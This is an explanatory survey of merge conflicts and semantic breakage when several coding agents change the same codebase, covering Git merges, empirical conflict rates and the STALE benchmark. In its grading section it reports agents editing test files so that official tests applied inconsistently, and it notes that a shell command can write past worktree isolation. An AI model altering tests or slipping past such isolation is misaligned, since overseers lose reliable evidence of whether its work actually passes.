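# Coordination failures among unsupervised coding agents sharing a codebase

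## How several coding agents come to work on the same code

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. Programmers give these agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and often several agents change the same program at the same time. Even if each agent does its own task correctly, the program can break when their changes are combined. The same thing happens when human programmers edit shared code without talking to each other, and most of the terms for it come from research on them.

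A program called the harness runs each agent in a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. An agent fixing a bug might search for a function, read it, change two lines, run the tests, get an error, change a third line, run the tests again and stop. Apart from its training, the model has only this conversation to work from, and the conversation has a maximum length, called the context window. Agents normally can't see each other's conversations, so information about agent A's work can reach agent B only through the files or a message.

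Coding tools now commonly let developers run agents in parallel. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code let one agent delegate work to parallel subagents. On randomly drawn tasks, this raised test pass rates by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. Claude Code also has a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, according to Anthropic's documentation. Developers also run several separate sessions side by side. *ParallelPilot* (Hosn, 2026) presents a planning and monitoring display for this. In a trial on short coding tasks, the 16 participants completed 63% more tickets with the display but did not feel significantly more in control of the agents.

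It is less clear how many developers run several agents in parallel. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and daily use was more common with several specialised agents (85%) than with a single one (54%). But TraeAI reports results, apparently from the same survey of about 1,100 people, in which 68% preferred a single-agent setup and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. Some developers therefore use parallel agents regularly, but most probably don't yet.

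### Repositories, branches and worktrees

A *repository* holds a program's files together with their history. Over 90% of developers report using Git to manage that history (Glodny, 2025, *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*). Git stores the history as *commits*. A commit is a snapshot of all the files at one moment, plus a pointer to the commit or commits it was made from. Git's commands often display a commit as a list of changes, which Git works out by comparing snapshots. A *patch* is a set of edits that turns one version of the files into another.

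A *branch* is a name that points to a commit and moves forward as new commits arrive. Most projects have a main branch, and programmers start side branches from it for their own work. *Merging* two branches creates a new commit that is supposed to contain the changes from both.

Two agents working in the same directory can overwrite each other's files. The usual remedy is a *worktree*, which Anthropic describes as a separate working directory with its own files and branch but the same underlying history. Claude Code blocks a session isolated in a worktree from directly editing the main copy of the files, but a shell command such as `cp` can still write there. A worktree separates only files. Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions*, a programmer's account of the problem, that agents in separate directories may still run their tests against the same database. Agents that cannot disturb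 each other's files are also less likely to notice each other, so an incompatibility can go undetected until somebody merges the branches.

On hosting services such as GitHub, the merge usually goes through a *pull request*, which shows the proposed changes and lets people comment or object. Most projects also have a *test suite*, a collection of small programs that run the code and check its results against the expected ones. *Continuous integration* is the practice of combining changes often and having a server build the program and run the tests on each change. This catches many problems, but it can miss those that arise between changes tested separately. If two pull requests pass their tests at ten o'clock and are both merged at eleven, neither test run included the other change, so the tests have to be run again on the combined code to check whether the two work together.

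### A three-way merge on five lines

Git merges two versions of a file by comparing both with a third, their *base*, which is normally the most recent version the two branches have in common. For example, two agents might edit a function that computes what a customer owes. Agent A's task is to give a 10% discount on the goods, and Agent B's is to round the result to two decimal places.

| Line | Base | Agent A | Agent B | Merged |
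|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def total(prices):` | unchanged | unchanged | `def total(prices):` |
| 2 | `goods = sum(prices)` | `goods = sum(prices) * 0.9` | unchanged | `goods = sum(prices) * 0.9` |
| 3 | `shipping = 5` | unchanged | unchanged | `shipping = 5` |
| 4 | `due = goods + shipping` | unchanged | unchanged | `due = goods + shipping` |
| 5 | `return due` | unchanged | `return round(due, 2)` | `return round(due, 2)` |

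Git first compares the base with A's version and with B's version. Lines 1, 3 and 4 are the same in all three, so Git uses them to line the versions up, which leaves two places where something changed. *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for each such place. If only one side differs from the base, the merge tool takes that side. If both sides made the identical change, the tool takes it once. If the base and both sides all differ, the tool reports a conflict. Only A changed line 2 and only B changed line 5, so Git takes both edits, and the merged function discounts and rounds. This is a *clean merge*, meaning that the tool found no overlapping edits.

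If B's task is instead to ignore refunds, which appear in the list as negative prices, B rewrites line 2 as `goods = sum(p for p in prices if p > 0)`. The base, A and B now have three different versions of line 2. Git stops, writes both A's and B's versions into the file between markers, and leaves the choice to whoever runs the merge. A programmer can easily see that the correct line should filter the prices and then multiply by 0.9, but neither version does both, and Git has no rule for combining them.

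Git would also fail to merge the patches if B had only raised the shipping charge on line 3. That edit has nothing to do with A's discount, but no unchanged line separates the two edits, so Git treats lines 2 and 3 as one block in which all three versions differ. Schesch and colleagues cite an earlier study of 51,007 conflicting merges in which programmers resolved between 24% and 85% of such adjacent-line conflicts by keeping both edits. A *textual conflict* occurs when two patches change the same or adjacent lines and the tool cannot combine them automatically.

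These rules have exceptions. Glodny, who worked through Git's source code, found that when two branches add different lines at the same position, Git sometimes keeps both, one after the other in arbitrary order, and reports no conflict. He also replayed 57,050 file merges from Git's own history with four methods of computing differences. Only four of the merges were clean under every method but gave different results. The larger limitation is that Git by default checks only whether whole lines of text are identical, not what the program does, so a clean merge, as Hall puts it, "only proves Git could combine the files."

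### Who hands out the work, and who checks it

An agent works *unsupervised* when no person reads or approves its work after the task is assigned and before the changes are merged. Detailed instructions at the start, an inspection after the merge, automatic tests and review by another agent don't count as supervision. Strictly, approving a pull request without opening it does count. Some tools encourage unsupervised work. Anthropic's *Agent view* recommends its screen of parallel sessions for independent tasks that the user doesn't need to watch at every step, although the user can still read the results before merging them.

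Agents can come to work on the same code in two quite different ways. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a program in which one line sorts a list of names. One request is for sorting that ignores capital letters, and another is for an option to sort in descending order.

If both requests come from one *principal*, the person or organisation whose request an agent carries out, they can go to an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that sees the whole job, splits it and assigns the parts. Because the orchestrator sees both requirements, it can notice the clash and plan a single sorting call that meets both. It may still plan badly. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when one subagent discovers something that matters to another, the information has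 to pass through the orchestrator, and that details often get lost after several such handoffs.

If the requests come from two principals who have never spoken, each agent receives only its own principal's request. Both agents may then replace the same sorting call, each with code that satisfies its own request and leaves out the other. Mediratta and colleagues call this setting multi-agent "by necessity", because the requests arise separately and someone would have to collect them before giving them to one agent. Collecting two requests is easy, but they argue that in a codebase with thousands of principals, a central collector would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

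Agents that share a principal may be no better informed than agents with different principals. This happens, for example, when one developer starts four sessions and writes a separate instruction for each without comparing the instructions.

### Four choices that fix an arrangement

With ParallACT, a benchmark of paired coding tasks, Mediratta and colleagues describe any way of organising the agents by four choices.

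The *execution schedule* determines when each agent acts. Agents can take turns, each starting from the code the previous one left, or work at the same time from the same starting version. The *observation model* determines what each agent sees: its own copy of the files, the current state of the other agent's work, or that state and its history. The *communication model* determines whether agents can exchange messages and how, such as through a shared file to which both append notes or an inbox for each agent. The *combination rule* determines how to combine their edits: apply one set after the other, use Git's merge and count any conflict as a failure, or pass the conflict to another language model to resolve.

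These choices depend on each other. For example, if agents take turns on one copy of the files, they don't need to merge their work, but the second agent has to wait for the first. Anthropic's documentation describes several combinations available in Claude Code alone.

| | Subagents | Sessions in agent view | Agent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates | The main agent | The user | A lead agent |
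| Where results and messages go | Results return to the main agent's conversation | Results go to the user; the agent can also pass findings between sessions | Teammates message each other directly and may share a task list |
| Files | A separate worktree for each, if the user wants it | A separate worktree before any edit | No separate worktrees, so each teammate needs its own set of files |

Of these arrangements, agents in a team communicate the most and have the least separation between their files. Osmani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Swarms* that when two teammates edit the same file, they overwrite each other's changes. This can happen before Git has two versions to compare.

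### Competence failures and integration failures

The combined program can fail for two different reasons. One is a *competence failure*, in which an agent's patch fails the tests of its own task. In the five-line function above, Agent A's test checks that goods priced at 40 and 60 cost 95 in total, which is 90 after the discount plus 5 for shipping. If A multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.9, the function returns 15 and A's own test fails.

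Suppose instead that A writes the discount correctly and B correctly leaves out refunds. B's test checks that adding a refund of 20 to an order doesn't change the total. Each patch passes its own test, but both rewrite line 2. A combination rule that keeps both lines lets the last one replace the other's value. If B's line is last, the discount disappears and A's test fails with a total of 105. If A's line is last, refunds count again and B's test fails. This is an *integration failure*, in which every patch passes its own tests but their combination fails.

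Two patches can merge without a textual conflict and still produce a program that fails to build or behaves wrongly. This is called a *semantic conflict*. In an example from Schesch and colleagues, one branch renames the function `mult` to `multiply` while the other adds a call to `mult`. The edits are on different lines, so Git merges them cleanly, but the new call fails because `mult` no longer exists. The rename broke an *interface*, the names, arguments, return values and rules through which one part of a program uses another.

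Only an integration failure is a coordination failure. A's wrong factor would have failed its test even without B, and no message from B about refunds would have corrected it. In the other two cases, neither agent made a mistake about its own task. Instead, an agent didn't know about the other's edit, or the two hadn't agreed on what to do with it.

Distinguishing a competence failure from an integration failure depends on the tests. If a wrong patch passes a thin test suite and a later test exposes the error, the competence failure will look like an integration failure. The distinction also requires tests that can check each patch separately. Mediratta and colleagues had such tests only for the tasks in which two requests compete for the same code. Where the tasks were two halves of one connection, a single test ran both halves together, and the researchers had to read the patches to find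 out what had gone wrong.

An integration failure may also occur on a combined job that would have been too hard for one agent. Measuring coordination therefore requires a *single-agent baseline*, in which one agent receives all the tasks. *Joint success* means that the combined code passes the tests for every agent's task. The *coordination gap* is the baseline's success rate minus the joint success rate of separate agents on the same tasks. If one agent solves 60 of 100 pairs of tasks and two separate agents solve 20, the gap is 40 percentage points. The 40 pairs that the single agent failed don't provide evidence about coordination.

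## Edits to the same lines: how often changes collide

Textual conflicts are the easiest collisions to count, because Git reports them. Git also keeps the versions that went into each merge, so researchers can rerun old merges and count how many conflict. They did this for human projects long before coding agents opened pull requests.

### Conflicts between human programmers

*Understanding predictive factors for merge conflicts* (Dias, Borba and Barreto, 2020) repeated 73,504 merges from 100 Ruby and 25 Python web projects. Conflicts occurred in 13.4% of the Ruby merges and 10.0% of the Python ones, but rates for individual projects ranged from 0.9% to 54.5% in Ruby and from 2.1% to 37.5% in Python. *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) found conflicts in almost one in five merges across 143 open-source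 projects. A rate of 10% to 20% therefore seems typical, though it's a poor guide to any particular project. These studies also miss conflicts that occur when developers use Git's `rebase` command to move their commits on top of the newest version, because rebasing leaves no merge commit for researchers to repeat.

Most conflicts don't require much new code. Ghiotto and colleagues collected 175,805 conflicting chunks, or blocks of lines where two versions clash, from 2,731 open-source Java projects. *How code composition strategies affect merge conflict resolution?* (Campos Junior, de Menezes and colleagues, 2024) summarises how developers resolved them. Developers kept the whole version from the branch they were working on in 50% of the chunks and the whole incoming version in 25%. They put one version after the other in 3%, combined selected lines in 9% and wrote new code in 13%. Half of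 the chunks resolved by combining lines were no more than six lines long. Keeping one version is easy but discards the other edit, which is fine if both edits fix the same bug, but not if one adds a discount and the other excludes refunds.

In *Indicators for Merge Conflicts in the Wild*, Leßenich, Siegmund and colleagues tested seven possible indicators of merge conflicts on 21,488 merges from 163 Java projects. None correlated strongly with the number of conflicts in a merge, which surprised the researchers. They had derived the indicators from a survey of 41 developers, of whom 83% worried about branches with many commits, 73% about people working on the same files, and 51% about large commits.

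Dias and colleagues had more success predicting whether a merge conflicts at all, which is an easier question. The web projects they studied organise much of their code into *slices*. The slice for blog posts, for example, contains the files that store posts, handle requests for them and display them. When both branches had changed the same slice, the odds of a conflict were 6.13 times as high in Ruby and 4.39 times as high in Python. The online appendix to *Understanding Predictive Factors for Merge Conflicts* gives lower ratios for Ruby, between 3.8 and 5.2, from models that also include factors such as the number of commits. Dias and colleagues also found that more developers, more changed files and longer-lived branches made a conflict more likely. But they couldn't predict how many conflicts a merge would have, so their results are compatible with those of Leßenich and colleagues.

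This suggests giving agents tasks in different slices, but that would not prevent every conflict. In 42.7% of the conflicting merges in the Ruby projects and 29.2% of those in the Python projects, the branches had no slice in common. Git normally reports a conflict only if both sides changed the same file, so most of these conflicts must have been in files outside any slice, such as shared configuration.

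Parallel work is also associated with defects. Perry, Siy and Votta (2001) studied the change history of a telephone-switch system in *Parallel Changes in Large-Scale Software Development* and found that components with more parallel work had more quality problems. Brindescu and colleagues found that code involved in a merge conflict was twice as likely to have a bug. Neither result proves that parallel work caused the defects, since complicated code may both need more edits and contain more bugs.

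### Why conflicts grow faster than the number of patches

Suppose that any two patches written at the same time conflict with probability *p*. Each of *n* patches can form a pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the pairs are independent, meaning that a conflict in one pair makes a conflict in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that no pair conflicts is

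(1 − *p*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The table works this out for *p* = 0.02. Its last column drops the assumption of independence.

| Patches | Pairs | Expected number of conflicting pairs | Chance of no conflict if pairs are independent | Chance of no conflict if all conflicts are in one busy file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 496 | 9.92 | 0.00004 | 0.05 |

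A 2% risk of conflict between any two agents hardly matters when only two are working. With eight agents, the chance of at least one conflict is close to 50%, and with 32 a conflict is practically certain.

Conflicts between different pairs of patches are not independent when a few files attract most of the edits. The last column shows the case where all conflicts occur in one file, such as a list of a website's pages to which many new features add a line. Each patch edits this file with probability *h* = 0.14, and any two patches that edit it conflict. A given pair still conflicts about 2% of the time, because 0.14 × 0.14 is roughly 0.02. But the whole batch is free of conflict whenever at most one patch edits the file, which has probability (1 − *h*)^*n* + *nh*(1 − *h*)^(*n* − 1) for *n* patches. For 32 patches this is about 0.05, a thousand times the figure for independent pairs.

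The expected number of conflicting pairs is the same in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the pairs are independent. With one busy file, the conflicts are spread less evenly across batches, so some batches have none and others have many. For agents, the formula therefore predicts the growth in conflicting pairs more reliably than the exact chance of a clean batch, which depends on where the edits fall. Doubling the number of concurrent patches should roughly quadruple the number of conflicting pairs, as long as *p* stays the same.

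In practice *p* will vary. An orchestrator can lower it by assigning agents to different parts of the program, or raise it by splitting one small feature among several agents.

The human rates above are the share of merges that conflict, while *p* is the chance that two given patches conflict. A branch has to merge with everything other people have added since it started. If *p* is 0.02 and ten other patches have been added in that time, the chance of conflicting with at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Human projects could therefore have conflicts in 10% to 20% of merges even if only 2% of pairs of patches conflict.

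### Agents' pull requests against the main code

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) looked for merge conflicts in pull requests from five coding agents. They started with AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 such requests on GitHub, and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had been closed without merging. They could run the merge for 107,026 of these. For open requests, they used Git to merge the agent's branch into the current version of its target branch. For closed ones, they reconstructed the target branch as it stood when the request was closed.

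Git reported a conflict in 29,609 cases, or 27.67%. The median conflicting request had conflicts in two files, but a few requests with very large conflicts raised the average to 4.36 files and 540 lines.

The conflict rate ranged from 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex, with Cursor at 20%, Devin at 23% and Claude Code at 26%. These figures aren't a reliable ranking of the agents, because Ogenrwot and Businge compared the raw rates without adjusting for the projects in which people used each agent, the size of the tasks or how long the requests stayed open. Any of these could produce such differences. Larger requests did conflict more often, up to a point. Ogenrwot and Businge sorted the requests into ten groups by the number of added and deleted lines. In the group with a median of 2 lines, 9.9% conflicted. The rate was nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines and levelled off at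 32% to 33% for medians between 46 and 185 lines, before falling slightly for the largest requests.

The more serious limitation is that the sample contains only requests that had not merged. Ogenrwot and Businge left out merged requests because Git doesn't record the conflicts that developers resolve before a merge. Unmerged requests probably conflict more often than merged ones, because a conflict can stop a request from merging and an abandoned request goes out of date as the main code changes. The 27.67% is therefore not the conflict rate of agents' pull requests in general. If none of the requests outside the sample had ever conflicted, the 29,609 conflicts would amount to about 3% of the whole collection. The true share must be higher, because some merged requests will have had conflicts that somebody resolved.

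Conflicts also don't seem to be a common reason for rejecting agents' work. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study in which Watanabe and colleagues attributed just over 1.1% of rejections to conflicts.

### Agents' pull requests against each other

A conflict in AgenticFlict may well be between an agent's edit and a person's. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) instead merged agents' pull requests with each other, using a smaller part of AIDev with 33,596 requests in 2,807 repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same repository. But the overlap was highly concentrated, with ten repositories accounting for 91.4% of the 580,913 overlapping pairs.

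To keep those ten from dominating the results, Xu and colleagues tested only one pair from each of 747 repositories. They fetched both branches and ran Git's three-way merge in memory. This worked for 716 pairs:

| Pair | Pairs tested | Conflicts | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same agent product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| From different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

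"The same product" means, for instance, that both requests came from Codex. It doesn't mean that a single running agent wrote both, or that either agent knew about the other.

Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files. Files that list a program's external libraries, which developers often suspect of causing conflicts, made up only 3.9%. In 57.6% of the reported conflicts, both sides had changed the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one side had edited a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Resolving a conflict over a deleted file may require deciding whether the program still needs it.

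The researchers later withdrew their suggestion that the gap between 19.8% and 41.7% arises because agents from different companies get in each other's way. Only 122 of the 2,807 repositories had overlapping requests from different products, and these may be places where conflicts are common anyway. A follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared the two kinds of pair within the 60 repositories that had both. Pairs from the same product conflicted in 17 repositories (28.3%) and pairs from different products in 26 (43.3%). A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (*p* = 0.078), which misses the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also calculated how often mixed pairs should conflict given each product's own conflict rate, and got 37.4%,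 not far below the observed 41.7%. Mixing products may still cause some conflicts, but 60 repositories are too few to tell.

The follow-up also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests had no changed file in common, so the conflict wasn't between the two agents' own edits. This can happen when the branches start at different times. Suppose Agent A starts a branch in January, a person edits `billing.py` on the main branch in February, and Agent B starts a branch in March. B's branch includes the February edit, and Git treats that edit as part of B's side because it compares both branches with their last common version, from January. If A has changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict between A and B, although B never touched the file.

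Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild these 79 pairs so that both patches started from the same version. They succeeded with 48, all of which merged cleanly. The other 31 attempts failed for technical reasons. The two agents' edits alone could therefore have caused conflicts in at most 119 of the 715 pairs in this analysis, or 17%. The sample deliberately overrepresents mixed pairs, so this figure isn't an estimate for agents' pull requests in general.

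Across all pairs, conflicts are probably much rarer. The follow-up lists the changed files for 577,045 overlapping pairs, and only 7.38% of these share a file. Among 5,936 pairs that shared source files and that developers eventually merged, 21.1% conflicted when the researchers repeated the merge. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 1.6%, close to the 2% in the worked example. The estimate is crude because the second percentage leaves out requests that never merged and a few very busy repositories supply most of the pairs.

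The large gap between this estimate and the first study's 19.8% seems to come mainly from what each study counts. Testing one pair per repository gives a small project with two open requests the same weight as a huge one with hundreds, and two patches are more likely to overlap in a project with few files. For someone running eight agents on a small program, the higher figure may be more relevant. With *p* = 0.2, the formula predicts conflicts in 5 or 6 of the 28 pairs and a 0.2% chance that all eight patches merge cleanly, though the 0.2% again assumes independence.

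### Do agents conflict more than people?

The 27.67% rate for agents' unmerged requests isn't directly comparable with the 10% to 20% typical of human merges, because the human studies repeated merges that somebody had completed, whereas AgenticFlict contains only requests that hadn't merged. The 19.8% from Xu and colleagues isn't comparable with the human rates either, because it comes from pairs of open requests, many of which nobody would have merged with each other. A fair test would compare people's and agents' pull requests of similar size and age in the same repositories. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add human pull requests from those repositories to their dataset.

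Agents could cause many more conflicts even if their patches were no more likely to conflict than people's. A team with 4 changes in progress has 6 pairs that could conflict. If agents raise that to 16 changes, there are 120 pairs and, at the same *p*, 20 times as many conflicts. The pull-request data show a lot of concurrent work, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how much human requests overlap in the same projects. They also took only one pair from each repository, so they did not test how conflicts increase as more requests are open at once. The pairwise formula is therefore plausible, but these datasets don't confirm it.

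There is some evidence that agents' conflicts resemble human ones once they occur. In a pilot with 162 conflicts between agents' pull requests, Subramanian and colleagues compared each conflicting block with the code the project finally adopted. Among the blocks they could locate, the adopted code exactly matched the later request's version in 49.6% and the earlier one's in 28.4%, a total of 78%. Developers kept one whole version or the other in 75% of the human conflicts in Java projects. The pilot doesn't distinguish blocks that a person resolved from those that an agent did.

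All of this evidence is about fairly old agents. The pull requests that Xu and colleagues studied end in July 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. A better model may write a more accurate patch, but it can't avoid lines that another agent is editing unless it can find out about those edits. Neither dataset separates unsupervised work from pull requests that people read, so the conflict rate for unsupervised agents remains unknown.

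## Changes that merge cleanly and break each other

Semantic conflicts get through a merge that a textual conflict would stop, so the fault appears only when somebody builds or runs the program. The conflict rates for agents' pull requests exclude semantic conflicts, because Xu et al. and Subramanian et al. checked only whether Git could combine the text.

Some semantic conflicts are *build failures*, in which the merged code doesn't compile or fails an automatic check of its structure. For example, one patch adds a required argument to a function while another adds a call without that argument. Others are *behavioural failures*, in which the program builds but does the wrong thing. A Java compiler rejects a call to a function that no longer exists, but in Python the same call normally fails only when the program reaches that line, so Python projects depend more on their tests. Xu and colleagues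 use "semantic conflict" only for behavioural failures, while *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) calls the two kinds of conflict static and dynamic.

Few patches come with a specification of their intended behaviour to check the merged program against, so researchers look for *interference* instead. *RefFilter* (2025) defines interference as the merged program's failure to preserve behaviour that one of the patches established, or behaviour that neither patch changed.

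Interference isn't always a mistake. Suppose Agent A discounts the goods by 10% on line 2 of the earlier five-line function, and Agent B adds a handling fee of 2 on line 4. For goods priced at 40 and 60, A's test checks for a total of 95 and B's checks for 107. The merged function returns 97, which is the right price if both requests apply, but both tests fail. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* that telling interference from a real conflict requires knowing what the developers intended.

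### A cache and a bulk update

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a behavioural failure. A program stores prices in a database and has one function to read a price and another to update it. Agent A's task is to add a *cache*, which keeps a copy of each price in memory after the first read. A also makes the update function delete the copy when the price changes. Agent B's task is to let users change many prices at once, so B adds a bulk-update function that writes directly to the database. If B's function is far enough from the lines that A edited, Git merges the two patches cleanly.

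| Step | A's version | B's version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price | Returns 100 and keeps a copy | Returns 100 | Returns 100 and keeps a copy |
| Change it to 80 | The update function writes 80 and deletes the copy | The bulk update writes 80 | The bulk update writes 80 but leaves the copy |
| Read it again | Returns 80 | Returns 80 | Returns 100 |

A's patch introduces a rule that any code changing a price must also delete the cached copy. B's function breaks this rule because B started from a version that had no cache. No function's name or arguments changed, so the merged code would compile without errors.

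The agents' own tests would probably miss the fault too. A test has to read a price, run the bulk update and read the price again to expose it. A can't write that test because A's version has no bulk update. B could write it but has little reason to, since in B's version an earlier read can't affect a later one.

Two patches can also break each other by doing the same job. Da Silva and colleagues describe a case based on jsoup, a Java library, in which a text-cleaning function made two calls that each removed extra spaces. Two developers each noticed that one call was redundant, but they deleted different ones, so the merged program no longer removed extra spaces. Two agents with the same clean-up task could easily do this. Changes can also break each other when two agents build the two sides of one connection and the interfaces don't match, as in ParallACT.

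### How often people's clean merges fail

In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), Brun, Holmes and colleagues repeated historical merges from nine open-source projects. They also built and tested the merged code for the three projects whose test suites they could run.

| Project | Merges | Textual conflicts | Clean merges | Failed to build | Failed tests | Clean merges that failed |
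|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 1,135 | 2 | 53 | 5% |
| Perl5 | 185 | 14 | 171 | 7 | 51 | 34% |
| Voldemort | 147 | 25 | 122 | 15 | 5 | 16% |
| Total | 1,694 | 266 | 1,428 | 24 | 109 | 9% |

The paper's text gives the share of clean merges that failed as 33%, but by its own counts the share is 9% (133 of 1,428). Those 133 failures are 33% of all 399 conflicts, including the textual ones. The journal version, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013), *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, gives the correct figure in one place and repeats the error in others.

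Even the 9% is uncertain. Brun and colleagues assumed that developers commit only code that passes its tests. If one side was already broken before the merge, its failure would look like a conflict, which might explain part of the high rate for Perl5. On the other hand, tests can miss conflicts, as in the cache example.

Uber's engineers used a stricter definition in *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019), a study of nine months of changes to the company's Android and iOS code. They counted a "real conflict" only if the earlier changes worked together, the newest change worked by itself, and all of them together broke the main branch. The probability of a real conflict was 5% with two concurrent changes to the same logical part of the code, and 40% with 16. If the newest of the 16 changes had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with each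 of the other 15, the probability would be 54%, so real conflicts grew somewhat more slowly than independence predicts.

Sometimes no single pair of changes causes the problem. Before one release of its rider app, Uber merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower, and engineers spent several hours finding the few responsible. Uber now builds and tests waiting changes in combination before merging them. But *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system aborted many builds early and that small changes had to wait behind larger conflicting ones.

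### Generating the missing tests

A research group around Paulo Borba in Brazil has tried to detect semantic conflicts by generating new tests. The group's tool, SAM, builds four versions of a program: the common base, each developer's version and the merged one. It then generates tests from the two developers' versions and runs them on all four. In the example with the extra spaces, a test that cleans a sentence and looks for double spaces passes on the first three versions and fails on the merged one, so SAM reports a conflict. SAM also reports a conflict when a test passes on one developer's version but fails on both the base and the merged version, because the merge has undone that developer's change.

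Da Silva and colleagues tried SAM on 85 pairs of changes, each pair to the same method, constructor or field of a Java program. They found interference in 28 pairs by reading the code. SAM detected 9 of these and raised 3 false alarms. One of the 9 was in HikariCP, which manages database connections. One developer had changed the starting value of a retry counter, and another had made a step run only if the counter was zero. In a generated test, the merged program reported −30 open connections instead of the expected 10.

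Some of the 85 pairs came from earlier studies of conflicts, and all of them involved edits to the same element, so 28 of 85 isn't an estimate of how common interference is. SAM skips merges where the two sides changed no element in common, so it would not examine the cache example, where A edited two functions and B added a third.

Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025), in *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, used the language model Code Llama 70B to write tests for 79 merge cases from the same collection. Across eight settings, the tests found 5 conflicts, including one the earlier tools had missed, and raised no false alarms. But only 5% to 12% of the tests compiled, and generating them for all eight settings took 132 hours. Code Llama is several generations old, so current models would probably do much better, but they would still have to guess which sequence of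 steps might expose a conflict.

Another approach is to analyse the merged code without running it. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* reports that this detects a good deal of interference, but that the false alarms could take a lot of work to check.

### Testing agents' patches alone and together

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure semantic conflicts between coding agents. They run the tests for both tasks on patch A alone, on patch B alone and on the merged code. Their *interference count* is the number of tests that pass with each patch alone and fail with both. If *F*(A), *F*(B) and *F*(A+B) are the sets of tests that fail in the three runs, the count is

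|*F*(A+B) ∖ (*F*(A) ∪ *F*(B))|

Several failing tests may come from one defect, so Xia and colleagues report whether any tests fail as well as how many. They merge the same patches that they tested separately, so random differences between two runs of an agent can't affect the result. They analyze a pair of patches only if each passes its own task's tests, which excludes cases where an agent failed at its own task. Audits of combined changes could use the same count of failing tests.

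STALE has three tiers of tasks, all run on Django, a Python framework for building websites.

In the *synthetic* tier, an agent was asked to write code that calls four small helper functions added to Django for the experiment. Meanwhile, a script changed between zero and four of the helpers by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing the type of result. With renames and added arguments, the interference count equalled the number of changed helpers in every trial, which is unsurprising because the agent had no way of knowing the new names or arguments. When the agent received a message of about 130 tokens describing the change, the average count across all three kinds of change fell from 2.50 to 0.04.

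The *mined* tier uses real pull requests that Django's maintainers had reviewed and merged. From 685 requests, Xia and colleagues formed 4,262 pairs in which both requests edited the same file. They kept the 417 pairs whose original human patches applied to a shared starting version and merged without a textual conflict, and where each request's tests failed before its patch and passed afterwards. Agents then wrote new patches for both tasks without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs on these pairs showed interference, with a single failing test.

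The *constructed* tier applies the three kinds of scripted change to 12 existing Django helpers. One of them, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. While a script renamed it, an agent wrote a new function that removes spaces and hyphens and then calls `phone2numeric`. The patches merged cleanly, but the new function failed because the old name no longer existed. GPT-5.5 produced interference in 105 of 108 such runs (97%).

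When the agent also received an accurate message about the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded (82%). Among the runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, which implies that about 12 of the 19 failures were textual conflicts. In the cases with added arguments, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself, which conflicted with the script's edit.

The researchers designed these tasks so that an uninformed agent would almost certainly fail, so the 97% shouldn't be taken as the failure rate to expect in practice. The 82% is more useful because it suggests that most of these failures came from missing information rather than a lack of skill. But each message fully described a finished change, and an agent working at the same time would rarely have such a description.

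### Two grading errors

The mined pairs initially seemed to show much more interference, which Xia and colleagues traced to two errors in their grading. First, agents sometimes edited the test files, which could prevent the official tests from being applied consistently. Second, the researchers had run only A's tests on A's patch and only B's tests on B's patch, but both sets on the merged code. If B's patch alone broke one of A's tests, the failure first appeared in the merged code and looked like interference.

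To fix this, the researchers discarded the agents' edits to test files and ran all the tests on each patch alone and on the merged code. Almost all the apparent interference disappeared.

However, the corrected rule may exclude too much. B's tests will usually fail on A's patch alone because it lacks the feature they test, and the rule then drops them from the count. In the cache example, a test of the bulk update fails on A's version, which has no bulk update, so the wrong price of 100 would not count as interference.

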